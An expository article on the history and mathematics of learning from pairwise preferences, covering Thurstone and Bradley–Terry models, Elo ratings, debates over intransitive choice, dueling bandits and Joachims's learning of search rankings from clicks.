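# Learning from pairwise human preferences before large language models: ranking, dueling bandits and preference-based reinforcement learning

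## What a pairwise comparison tells a learner

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a branch of statistics and machine learning that uses judgments about which of two options is better. Psychologists have used it to measure attitudes, search engineers have used it to choose between ranking algorithms, and roboticists have used it to teach robots movements that are hard to specify with a formula. Developers of large language models now use it to steer what the models write.

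It is much easier for a person to say which of two lists of search results is better than to score either one out of 100. The person would more or less have to invent the score, and might invent a different one tomorrow. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues give the taste of food and the attractiveness of products as other examples of qualities that have no natural scale but are easy to compare. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) gives the example of a sports fan who finds it easier to say that football is better than tennis than to rate football at 48 out of 50 and tennis at 32.

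*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) compared people's direct choices between two items with choices inferred from their numerical ratings. The two sets differed by more than chance would explain, and the test relied on almost no assumptions about how people choose. This is decent evidence that people answer the two kinds of question differently. They may not compare two items by silently scoring both and picking the higher score, in which case asking for the scores would give a learner the same information and more. The study doesn't show which kind of answer is closer to what people actually want.

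A single comparison gives very little information, and the person may answer differently next time. The learner (the algorithm that collects the answers) therefore has to use many noisy judgments to work out a best option, a ranking, or a policy, which is a rule for how a robot or program should act.

### Preference probabilities

The usual way to describe the noise is to attach a probability to each pair. A philosopher and an economist, Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, began from the observation that people do not always choose the same way between the same two things, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. They wrote P(a,b) for the chance that a person who must choose between a and b chooses a. This is the preference probability. Because the person has to pick one of the two,

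P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1.

A subject who refused to choose would break the rule, though Davidson and Marschak report that all their subjects were "docile". Studies that allow ties often give half a point to each option, which on average has the same effect as tossing a coin.

The number can describe one person who wavers, choosing a on seven occasions out of ten, or a population in which 70% of people firmly prefer a and the rest firmly prefer b. Yue and colleagues take the population reading when they interpret their results as shares of a search engine's users. The formulas are the same either way, but in the population case the 30% are not making mistakes, and treating their answers as noise around a common truth is a substantive assumption.

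To estimate a preference probability, the learner can ask about the same pair repeatedly and count wins. The closer the probability is to 1/2, the harder it is to tell which option is better. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses the distance from 1/2 as its measure of difficulty. If option a wins 60% of the time, the observed share after 100 comparisons will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true one, which is enough to suggest that a is ahead. If a wins only 51% of the time, the same degree of confidence takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. At exactly 1/2, neither option is better, so no finite number of comparisons can identify a winner.

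The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten options to 499,500 for a thousand. If the learner assumes nothing about how the probabilities for different pairs are related, it has to estimate each one separately. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that the estimate for a pair is then the fraction of wins in that pair, and that there is no basis for predicting the result between two options that nobody has compared. Almost every method in this field therefore assumes some structure in these probabilities.

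### Utility and the link function

The most common structure is a hidden number for each option, its utility, which stands for how good the option is to the person judging. Davidson and Marschak define utility by what it has to do. A function u is a utility function if, for any four options,

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

A person chooses a over b more reliably than c over d when the gap in utility between a and b is wider. How often the person reverses a choice therefore gives information about the size of the gap. If the person always gave the same answers, a learner could infer only the order of the options.

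To go from utilities to actual probabilities the learner needs a link function F, an S-shaped curve that converts a difference in utility into a preference probability:

P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)).

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, ask only two things of F. It must never decrease, and it must satisfy F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that the chances of the two possible answers add up to one. The logistic curve is a common choice:

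F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic link gives the Bradley–Terry model. Another common link is the cumulative normal curve, and the choice between the two often matters little. For example, *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) notes that its estimation method, which uses the logistic link, adapts easily to the normal one.

Under the logistic model, two options with equal utility are each chosen half the time. If a has a utility of 2 and b a utility of 1, the difference is 1, and P(a,b) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The curve then flattens. Increasing the difference from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%, and a learner would need a very large number of answers to detect that change.

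Davidson and Marschak's definition of utility gaps fails at the flat end of the curve, where choices are certain. Everyone always takes six cents over five, and everyone always takes a large sum of money over nothing. Both probabilities equal 1, so the definition would make the two gaps in utility equal, which is absurd. Their theory excludes such cases by requiring every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Unanimous answers therefore tell a learner which option is better and set a minimum size for the gap, but give hardly any information about how much larger it is.

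Adding 100 to every utility changes 2 and 1 to 102 and 101, but the difference is still 1 and the preference probability is still 73%. The same holds for any constant and any link function, however many answers are collected. Comparisons can therefore determine differences in utility but not absolute levels. Shah and colleagues handle this by requiring the utilities to sum to zero, a convention that loses no information because the data could not have determined the sum. The unit is also partly a convention, because doubling every utility and stretching the link function by the same factor leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

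If people prefer one list of search results to another 73% of the time, both lists may be excellent or both may be useless, and more comparisons between them will not show which. The learner needs other information, such as a comparison with a third list whose quality is already known.

These assumptions reduce the number of values the learner must estimate for a thousand options from 499,500 to 999. The learner can also predict a probability for two options that nobody has compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons through other options connects them.

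### Stochastic transitivity

A learner can assume that preferences are transitive, which is weaker than assuming a utility scale. Ordinary transitivity means that a person who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. When answers are noisy, transitivity has to be defined on probabilities, and it has several versions of different strength. Suppose that P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2.

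Weak stochastic transitivity then requires that P(a,c) is at least 1/2. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c), and strong stochastic transitivity requires that it is at least the larger.

Suppose a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. Under the strong condition, a must beat c at least 90% of the time. If a beats c only 70% of the time, the weak and moderate conditions hold but the strong one fails. If a beats c only 40% of the time, even weak transitivity fails and the options form a cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a. When the probabilities describe a population, such a cycle can arise even if every person in it ranks the options consistently.

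Davidson and Marschak showed that the strong condition is equivalent to a perhaps more intuitive one: if a beats b at least half the time, a does at least as well as b against any third option. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) still uses the strong condition as a basic requirement for its models.

Every model with utilities and a link function F satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If a is above b and b is above c, the utility gap from a to c is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as wide as either. Since F never decreases, the probability of preferring a to c is at least as high as that of preferring a to b or b to c. Davidson and Marschak proved that the converse holds for three options, but it fails for four.

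Shah and colleagues illustrate the breakdown with four cars. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre of fuel, and they become less comfortable in the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if it travels at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8. The buyer always picks car 2 over car 4, because it travels 12 kilometres further per litre. These probabilities are compatible with strong stochastic transitivity.

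No set of utilities can produce these choice frequencies. Because 6/8 exceeds 5/8, the gap u(1) − u(2) must be wider than the gap u(3) − u(4). Adding u(2) − u(3) to both sides makes u(1) − u(3) wider than u(2) − u(4), so the buyer should choose car 1 over car 3 at least as reliably as car 2 over car 4, but the buyer does the opposite. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of F, so a different link function won't fix the model. The model fails because it gives each car a single hidden number, while this buyer weighs two qualities and switches between them.

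The four-car example is invented, so it shows only that the failure is possible. Shah and colleagues also cite experiments on human choice, published between 1959 and 1997, in which models with a single utility per option fitted poorly. One of those studies rejected every link function it tried but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held. A utility model is therefore best treated as a convenient approximation, and strong stochastic transitivity as a safer but looser assumption that can also fail.

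### Three different goals

Two learners can face the same options and the same noisy judges and still need quite different methods, depending on what they are for.

One goal is to estimate the utilities, or at least the whole ranking. For example, a researcher studying how the public ranks twenty crimes by seriousness cares about the bottom of the list as well as the top. All the answers may be collected before the analysis starts, and the estimate is judged by how close it is to the truth.

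Another goal is to find the best option with few questions. A food company that must pick one recipe out of twenty doesn't need the exact order of the bottom ten. Its learner can choose each question based on earlier answers and stop once it is confident enough. Success is measured by the number of questions, and every question counts the same, whichever recipes the tasters get. *Exploiting Transitivity for Top-k Selection with Score-Based Dueling Bandits* (2020) includes a common variant in which the learner must find the best few options.

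The last goal is to keep losses small while learning. Yue and colleagues give the example of a search system newly installed on a company's internal network, with several built-in ranking methods, one of which will suit that company's documents best. The judges are employees trying to get their work done. When the system tries a poor ranking method, an employee gets poor results, so comparing two bad methods does more harm than comparing two good ones. For the food company, neither comparison would have been worse than the other. A procedure that uses many questions to sort out the weaker options may be good for producing a ranking but wasteful here.

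### Bandits

The multi-armed bandit is the standard model of learning while losing little. It is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The learner faces several levers, called arms, each of which pays out at random around an unknown average. In every round it pulls one arm and sees only that arm's payout. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a balance between exploitation, which means staying with the arm that has paid best so far, and exploration, which means trying others that might pay better. A learner that only exploits can settle on the worse arm. Suppose arm 1 pays one coin 60% of the time, arm 2 pays one coin 50% of the time, and the learner starts by trying each arm once. In one run out of five, arm 1 pays nothing and arm 2 pays a coin. The learner then pulls arm 2 in every later round,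 because arm 1's average stays at zero and arm 2's can never fall that low. It loses 0.1 coins a round on average, or 1,000 coins over 10,000 rounds. This accumulated loss, measured against always pulling the best arm, is called regret. It equals the sum, over all the inferior arms, of the shortfall in average payout times the number of pulls. A good algorithm keeps exploring, but rarely enough that its regret per round shrinks towards zero. When the learner sees only which of two arms won a comparison, it has no payouts to add up, so regret must be redefined in terms of preference probabilities.

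### Reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, pulling an arm has no effect on later rewards, but in reinforcement learning an action can affect them. An agent, such as the program controlling a walking robot, observes a state (the positions and speeds of the robot's joints) and takes an action (a push from each motor). It then receives a new state and a number called the reward, perhaps the distance the robot has just moved forward. In the standard formulation, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy assigns actions to states, or, as *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its states, actions and rewards in order. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which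 can mean accepting a poor reward now to reach a better state later. If nobody can write the reward down, a person may still be able to watch two trajectories and say which looks better, and the learner can then treat a trajectory's total reward like the utility of a single option. But one answer now covers hundreds of actions, and the learner has to work out which of them made the difference.

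## Measuring preference from comparisons, 1927 to 1975

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Psychologists were fitting hidden utilities to comparisons long before computers, because they wanted to measure qualities that no instrument could, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed an explanation for why people comparing the same two samples don't always choose the same one. He argued that the impression a sample makes varies a little each time, and the observer prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

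Thurstone spaced his scale so that the impressions from any one sample follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The middle of the curve is the sample's scale value, which corresponds to its utility. The standard deviation is larger for an ambiguous sample than for a clear one. He admitted that the scale was "at best an artificial construct" and that he had defined it to make the curves normal. The definition can still be tested, because the spacing that makes one sample's impressions normal should also make the impressions from nearby samples normal.

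The difference between two normal impressions is normal too, which leads to the full law:

S1 − S2 = x · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2).

S1 and S2 are the scale values, σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of the two sets of impressions, and r is the correlation between them. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which raises r. A very fine sample can make the one beside it look worse, which lowers r. The number x is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the observed share of judgments that favour sample 1.

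If r could differ for every pair, each new pair would add one equation and one unknown, and nobody could solve the system. Thurstone therefore described five cases of the law, most of which simplify it with further assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets r to zero and gives every sample the same standard deviation, which becomes the unit of the scale. The square root is then √2, and

S1 − S2 = 1.414 · x.

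Suppose observers prefer sample 1 to sample 2 in 76% of comparisons. On a standard normal curve, 76% of the area lies to the left of 0.71, so the samples are about 0.71 standard deviations of the difference between impressions apart. Edward Thorndike had used that unit in his earlier handwriting scales. In Thurstone's unit, the distance is 1.414 × 0.71, or about 1.0.

Case V gives wrong distances when some samples are more ambiguous than others. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of three samples whose standard deviations are in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. Sample B is 1 unit above A, and C is 1.5 units above B. Case V would space the three evenly, because observers prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time.

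Thurstone also allowed answers from a group of judges in place of repeated answers from one observer. He thought this was safe as long as prejudices for or against some feature of the samples did not split the group.

### From chess strengths to the Bradley–Terry model

In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rate chess players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered his model in 1952, and it now carries their names. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, keeps Zermelo's term "strength" for the positive number π that the model gives each player. The chance that player i beats player j is

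P(i,j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. If a player's strength is π = e^u, where u is the player's utility, the win probability follows the logistic link function again. The scale of the strengths is arbitrary, like the zero point of utilities, so Newman sets their geometric mean to 1. A player's strength is then the odds of beating an average player.

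The logistic and normal curves are hard to tell apart with real data. Suppose a beats b 76% of the time and b beats c 76% of the time. Case V predicts that a will beat c 92% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry model predicts 91%. It would take more than 2,000 comparisons of a with c to separate the two predictions with reasonable confidence. In practice, the logistic curve is easier to work with because its algebra is simpler.

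### Fitting the strengths

The usual way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If w(i,j) is the number of times i beat j, and the games are independent, the probability of all the results together is

L = product over all i and j of [π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))]^w(i,j).

Taking the logarithm of L and setting its slope to zero for each player gives

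Σ w(i,j) = Σ (w(i,j) + w(j,i)) · π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)),

where both sums run over the opponents j. The left side is the number of games that i won. The right side is the number that the model expects i to win against the same opponents. At the best-fitting strengths, the two agree for every player.

No general formula solves these equations, because each player's strength depends on everyone else's. Zermelo's method starts from any positive values and repeatedly applies

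new π(i) = Σ w(i,j) / Σ [(w(i,j) + w(j,i)) / (π(i) + π(j))].

Newman rearranged the same equations into

new π(i) = Σ [w(i,j) · π(j) / (π(i) + π(j))] / Σ [w(j,i) / (π(i) + π(j))].

The numerator of this fraction sums the player's wins, with more weight on wins over strong opponents, and the denominator sums the player's losses, with more weight on losses to weak opponents.

Here are the results of 22 games among four teams, A to D. The table lists only the pairs that played each other.

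| Pair | Games | Won by the first team | Won by the second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A and D | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B and C | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| C and D | 4 | 1 | 3 |

All four strengths start at 1. In Newman's version, each of A's three wins and seven losses counts as 1/2, so A's new strength is 1.5/3.5, or 0.429. B's update uses this value and gives 1.172. C then gets 0.557 and D gets 1.694. Dividing all four by their geometric mean gives 0.516, 1.413, 0.672 and 2.041. After about a dozen rounds the strengths settle at 0.640 for A, 1.043 for B, 0.660 for C and 2.270 for D.

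With these strengths, the model predicts that D beats A with probability 2.270 / (2.270 + 0.640), or 78%. D won four of their five games, or 80%. The predictions for the other three pairs that played each other are about as close, but this is a weak test, because the model had three free parameters to fit four win rates and was tested on the same games it was fitted to. A harder test would be to predict the results of games between B and D, who never played each other. The model gives D a 69% chance of winning.

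Both methods reach the same answer and differ only in speed. In Newman's simulation of 50,000 games among 1,000 players, Zermelo's method needed 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's needed 12. With 247,531 human judgments about which of two photographed people looked older, the counts were 911 and 22. The gain was smallest for American football plays, at 49 rounds against 15. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) studies a family of methods that includes both, and its results also favour Newman's.

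### When there is no finite estimate

Some sets of results have no best-fitting strengths. If a and b have each beaten the other once, and each has beaten c once, then lowering c's strength always makes its two losses more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising as c's strength falls towards zero. At zero, c's utility would be minus infinity and c could never win, which two losses are not enough to establish.

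In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford gave the condition that rules this out. Whenever the options are split into two groups, at least one option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. The four teams meet this condition because A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. When the condition holds, exactly one set of finite strengths fits the results best, apart from the choice of scale.

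The estimated strengths may not be finite even if every option has won and lost at least once. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and the only other result is that A beat C. Multiplying the strengths of A and B by ten makes A's win over C more probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. This step can be repeated forever, so no finite strengths fit the results best. A single win by D over B would complete the chain of wins and make the estimates finite.

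The problem also occurs in real data. Newman had to drop three of 66 wild vervet monkeys from a dominance study before he could fit the model. He also describes a fix that keeps every player, which is to add two imaginary games per player against an average opponent, one won and one lost. This is the same as assuming in advance that a player's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The estimates are then always finite, but they move towards the average, especially for players with few real games.

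### Luce's choice axiom and rankings

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an assumption about choices among any number of options. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing a rather than b do not depend on what else is available. If a diner picks curry twice as often as pasta when those are the only dishes, the diner must still pick curry twice as often as pasta when soup is added to the menu. If no choice is ever certain, the axiom also implies that each option has a strength, and that the chance of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

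The axiom fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a diner chooses curry and pasta equally often, and the restaurant adds a second curry that is almost identical to the first. The two curries must be equally popular, so the axiom implies that the diner chooses each of the three dishes a third of the time. But the diner would probably still choose pasta about half the time and split the other half between the curries. This problem doesn't appear when people compare only two options, so a good fit to pairwise data is no evidence that the axiom holds for choices among more than two.

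Luce's rule also gives probabilities for whole rankings in the Plackett–Luce model, named after him and the statistician Robin Plackett, who published his version in 1975. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best option from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For the four teams, the chance that D comes first is 2.270/4.613, or 49%. The chance that B then comes first among the remaining three is 1.043/2.343, or 45%, and the chance that C beats A for third place is 51%. Multiplying these gives the order D, B, C, A a probability of only 11%, though it is the most likely of the 24 possible orders.

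*Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends Newman's method to comparisons of more than two competitors. The extended method needed about 5 to 400 times fewer rounds than the older method, depending on the data.

### Elo ratings

A chess federation cannot easily refit every player's strength after each game. The rating system that the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised around 1960 changes only the ratings of the two people who have just played. In its common modern form, the predicted chance that a player rated R1 beats a player rated R2 is

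P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with different units. A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning. After the game, each player's rating changes by

K · (result − predicted result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a fixed number such as 20. If the favourite in this example wins, they gain 20 × (1 − 0.76), or 4.8 points, and the opponent loses the same amount. If the favourite loses, 15.2 points go the other way.

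After every game, Elo's rule takes a small step up the slope of that game's log-likelihood. With respect to the winner's utility, this slope is 1 minus the predicted chance of that win. Search-engine researchers later trained neural networks with the same likelihood, and developers of language models use it to train and rank models.

Elo ratings can follow a player who improves, and they stay finite after any number of games even when Ford's condition fails, because no game can move a rating by more than K points. However, they depend on the order of the games, and they keep fluctuating even if nobody's true strength changes. A maximum-likelihood fit is better when all the results are available and the strengths have not changed.

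Elo's system counts a draw in chess as half a win. In 1970 the statistician R. R. Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to include the probability of a draw, which is highest when the players are evenly matched.

### Tversky's intransitive gambles

All these models put the options in a single order. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to find people whose choices would not fit any order. He used five gambles, each with one prize and a chance of winning nothing:

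| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw the prize as a number, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so the same students should choose e. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

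Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times in total, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and his statistical test rejected it for five of them.

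One student explained that he chose the gamble with the higher prize when the two gambles were close, and the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected participants in advance, keeping 15 of 36. Their choices formed a cycle in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% he would have expected from noisy but transitive choices.

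Tversky selected his participants, so these results cannot show how common such cycles are. He was only asking whether he could produce reliable intransitivity at all. The effect also depended on the gambles. When he tried three sets on 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, six when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together.

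### Were the cycles real?

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there was little good evidence of intransitive preferences. One of their objections was that Tversky had compared his results with a standard chi-square distribution, which is not valid for a hypothesis made up of inequalities, such as weak stochastic transitivity. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne redid the test correctly in 1985, only one of Tversky's violations was still significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the previous 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

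They also objected to weak stochastic transitivity itself as a test of what people prefer. They imagined a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her order of preference changes with the day. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices form a cycle overall, even though she ranks the three places consistently on any given day.

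If someone has a consistent ranking at every moment, and only the ranking changes, their choices must satisfy

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This holds because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. Tversky's student chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time. If the student's ranking varied between choices, a would still have to beat e at least 30% of the time, but it did so only 15% of the time. With only 20 choices per pair, chance can easily produce a gap this large. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of this student's choices together and found no significant violation (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight students violated the condition significantly.

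They then repeated the gambles with 18 new, unscreened students, using prizes adjusted for inflation. They added a set of gambles with equal average payouts and another with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only two of the 54 sets of answers violated the condition significantly, both from the same person, and chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. To check that the test could detect real violations, they simulated people whose choice probabilities were drawn at random from all those the condition rules out. The test caught 77% of them, but it could miss mild cycles much more often, because many of the simulated people would have been far more inconsistent than anyone Tversky described.

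Other researchers still defend Tversky's conclusion. A 2005 reanalysis by Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson favoured it over the alternatives they considered, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that those alternatives did not include changing rankings. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of the gambling task and fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The model described most individuals well, including many who violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted.

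Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested a different kind of gamble, based on a mathematical paradox. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern with lotteries designed this way, even after they had considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice. So it seems likely that some people do have cyclic preferences over carefully designed options, though Tversky's own data are too limited to establish this.

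Whether a cycle comes from intransitive preferences or from changing ones matters less for a learner that fits one utility per option, because the fit can be bad in both cases. In Tversky's table, the student with the 15% figure chose a 41 times out of 80, b 43 times, c 37, d 39 and e 40. When every pair is compared equally often, these totals determine the Bradley–Terry strengths, so the fitted strengths are almost equal. The model predicts that this student will choose each gamble between 44% and 56% of the time against any other, but the student chose b over c and e over a 85% of the time each.

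## Search engines learn from clicks, 1999 to 2012

Unlike Tversky's students, who answered the same questions week after week, people using a search engine rarely answer any, but the search engine can record every result they click. In 1999, William Cohen, Robert Schapire and Yoram Singer discussed learning rankings from such records, but they derived the data for their own experiments from explicit judgments. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, turned real clicks into pairwise comparisons and trained a ranking function on them.

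### Clicks as relative preferences

Search engine users apparently click on the most promising results they see, even if those results are poor, so a click doesn't necessarily mean that a page is good. Joachims had evidence of this from LASER, an older search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. People who judged the results of LASER's three ranking methods found large differences in quality. But over about 1,400 queries, the average position of the clicked results was nearly the same for all three methods, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, with margins of error of about one position.

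Suppose a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If people read the list from the top, this user saw result 2 and skipped it before clicking on result 3, so they probably preferred 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, they preferred 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The three clicks give five comparisons, but none between two clicked results and none involving results 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen.

In all of these comparisons, a lower result is preferred to a higher one, so a learner trained only on them could satisfy them all by reversing each list. Joachims therefore added 50 artificial comparisons for each clicked page, each ranking that page above another picked at random from the candidates. The added comparisons were not inferred from users' behavior, but they kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original.

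### The ranking support vector machine

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option its own strength, so it cannot score a page that nobody has compared yet. Joachims instead calculated a page's score from its features. For a query q and a page d, Φ(q,d) lists these features as numbers, such as how well the query's words match the page's title and whether Google ranks the page in its top ten. The algorithm learns a weight for each feature, and the score is the weighted sum w·Φ(q,d). All queries share the same weights, so comparisons from one query also affect the ranking for others.

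Ideally, the learner would find the weights that put as many of the observed pairs as possible in the right order. No efficient method is known for this problem, so Joachims replaced it with an easier one, the ranking support vector machine. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξ,

where, for every comparison in which page i beat page j on query q,

w·Φ(q,i) ≥ w·Φ(q,j) + 1 − ξ, and ξ ≥ 0.

Each comparison has a penalty ξ, which is the amount by which the preferred page's lead falls short of 1 point. If the page leads by 0.4, the penalty is 0.6, and if it trails by 0.5, the penalty is 1.5. The penalty is zero if the page leads by 1 point or more. The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Without it, the learner could turn any small lead into a lead of 1 by multiplying all the weights by a large number. The constant C sets how much the penalties count relative to ‖w‖².

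Joachims first tried this on 112 of his own queries from October 2001. With enough training queries, the learned function got about 10% of the held-out comparisons wrong, while Google and MSNSearch got far more wrong. The test wasn't quite fair, because the lists he had clicked on were mixtures of Google's and MSNSearch's results, and the comparisons he took from his clicks all went against the order of those lists.

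In a better test, about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Joachims's search engine, Striver, for their everyday searches. Striver collected results from five other search engines and reordered them. After training a ranking on 260 queries, Joachims mixed it with a competing one in a single list and recorded, for each query, which ranking's top results people clicked on more. The learned ranking beat Google on 29 queries, lost on 13 and tied on 46. It beat MSNSearch by 18 to 4. It also beat a simple merger of the five search engines' lists by 21 to 9, so combining several search engines cannot explain the whole improvement. All three differences were statistically significant.

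The weights made sense for this group. The largest went to a match between the query and the page's title, and pages from CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, also got a bonus. Google's rankings were among the features, so the experiment showed that clicks could improve on Google's results for one small group, but not that Striver could replace Google.

### What searchers look at

The rule for turning clicks into comparisons depends on people reading from the top. To check this, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They got usable recordings from 29 of 34 students in the first phase and 16 of 22 in the second. Of those 16, six saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two swapped, and five saw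 the whole list in reverse. None of them suspected that anyone had changed the results.

The students tended to read from the top. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%. They looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time, so the lack of a click there is weaker evidence that they rejected it.

The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first much more. Google might have put the better result first, so the researchers asked judges to order the results by how promising their summaries looked. With Google's original order, students who clicked on just one of the top two chose the first 19 times out of 20 when the judges preferred it. When the judges preferred the second, students chose it only two times out of seven. Seven choices are very few, but the pattern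 was similar when the researchers swapped the top two results, with the second getting seven clicks out of 17 when it was the better one. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, because the students seemed to trust Google to put the best result first.

The reversed list revealed another problem, which they called quality bias. When the results near the top were poor, students clicked on poorer results. The clicked results had an average rank of 3.27 with the reversed list and 2.67 with the other two, on the judges' ordering, where 1 is the most promising. A click may therefore mean only that the rest of the list was worse. *Using Clicks as Implicit Judgments* (2008) tested for this bias in another user study and found no systematic change in click behaviour as the results got better or worse. Although the two studies disagree about the bias, neither supports using clicks as an absolute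 measure of quality.

Joachims and colleagues then tested five rules for turning clicks into comparisons. The table shows how often each rule agreed with a judge who preferred one of the two results. In the second phase, the judges rated both the page summaries and the pages themselves.

| Rule | Phase 1, summaries | Phase 2, summaries | Phase 2, pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats every skipped result above it | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
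| The last clicked result beats every skipped result above it | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| A clicked result beats a skipped result directly above it | 82.3% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| A clicked result beats an unclicked result directly below it | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| A later click beats an earlier click | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Agreement between judges | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

The rule that Joachims used in 2002 is the first in the table. In the first phase, its accuracy was about nine points below the judges' agreement with each other, and in the second it matched their agreement on summaries. Swapping or reversing the list did not significantly change its accuracy. The rule avoids much of the trust bias because it uses a click only when the user has skipped a result that Google ranked higher.

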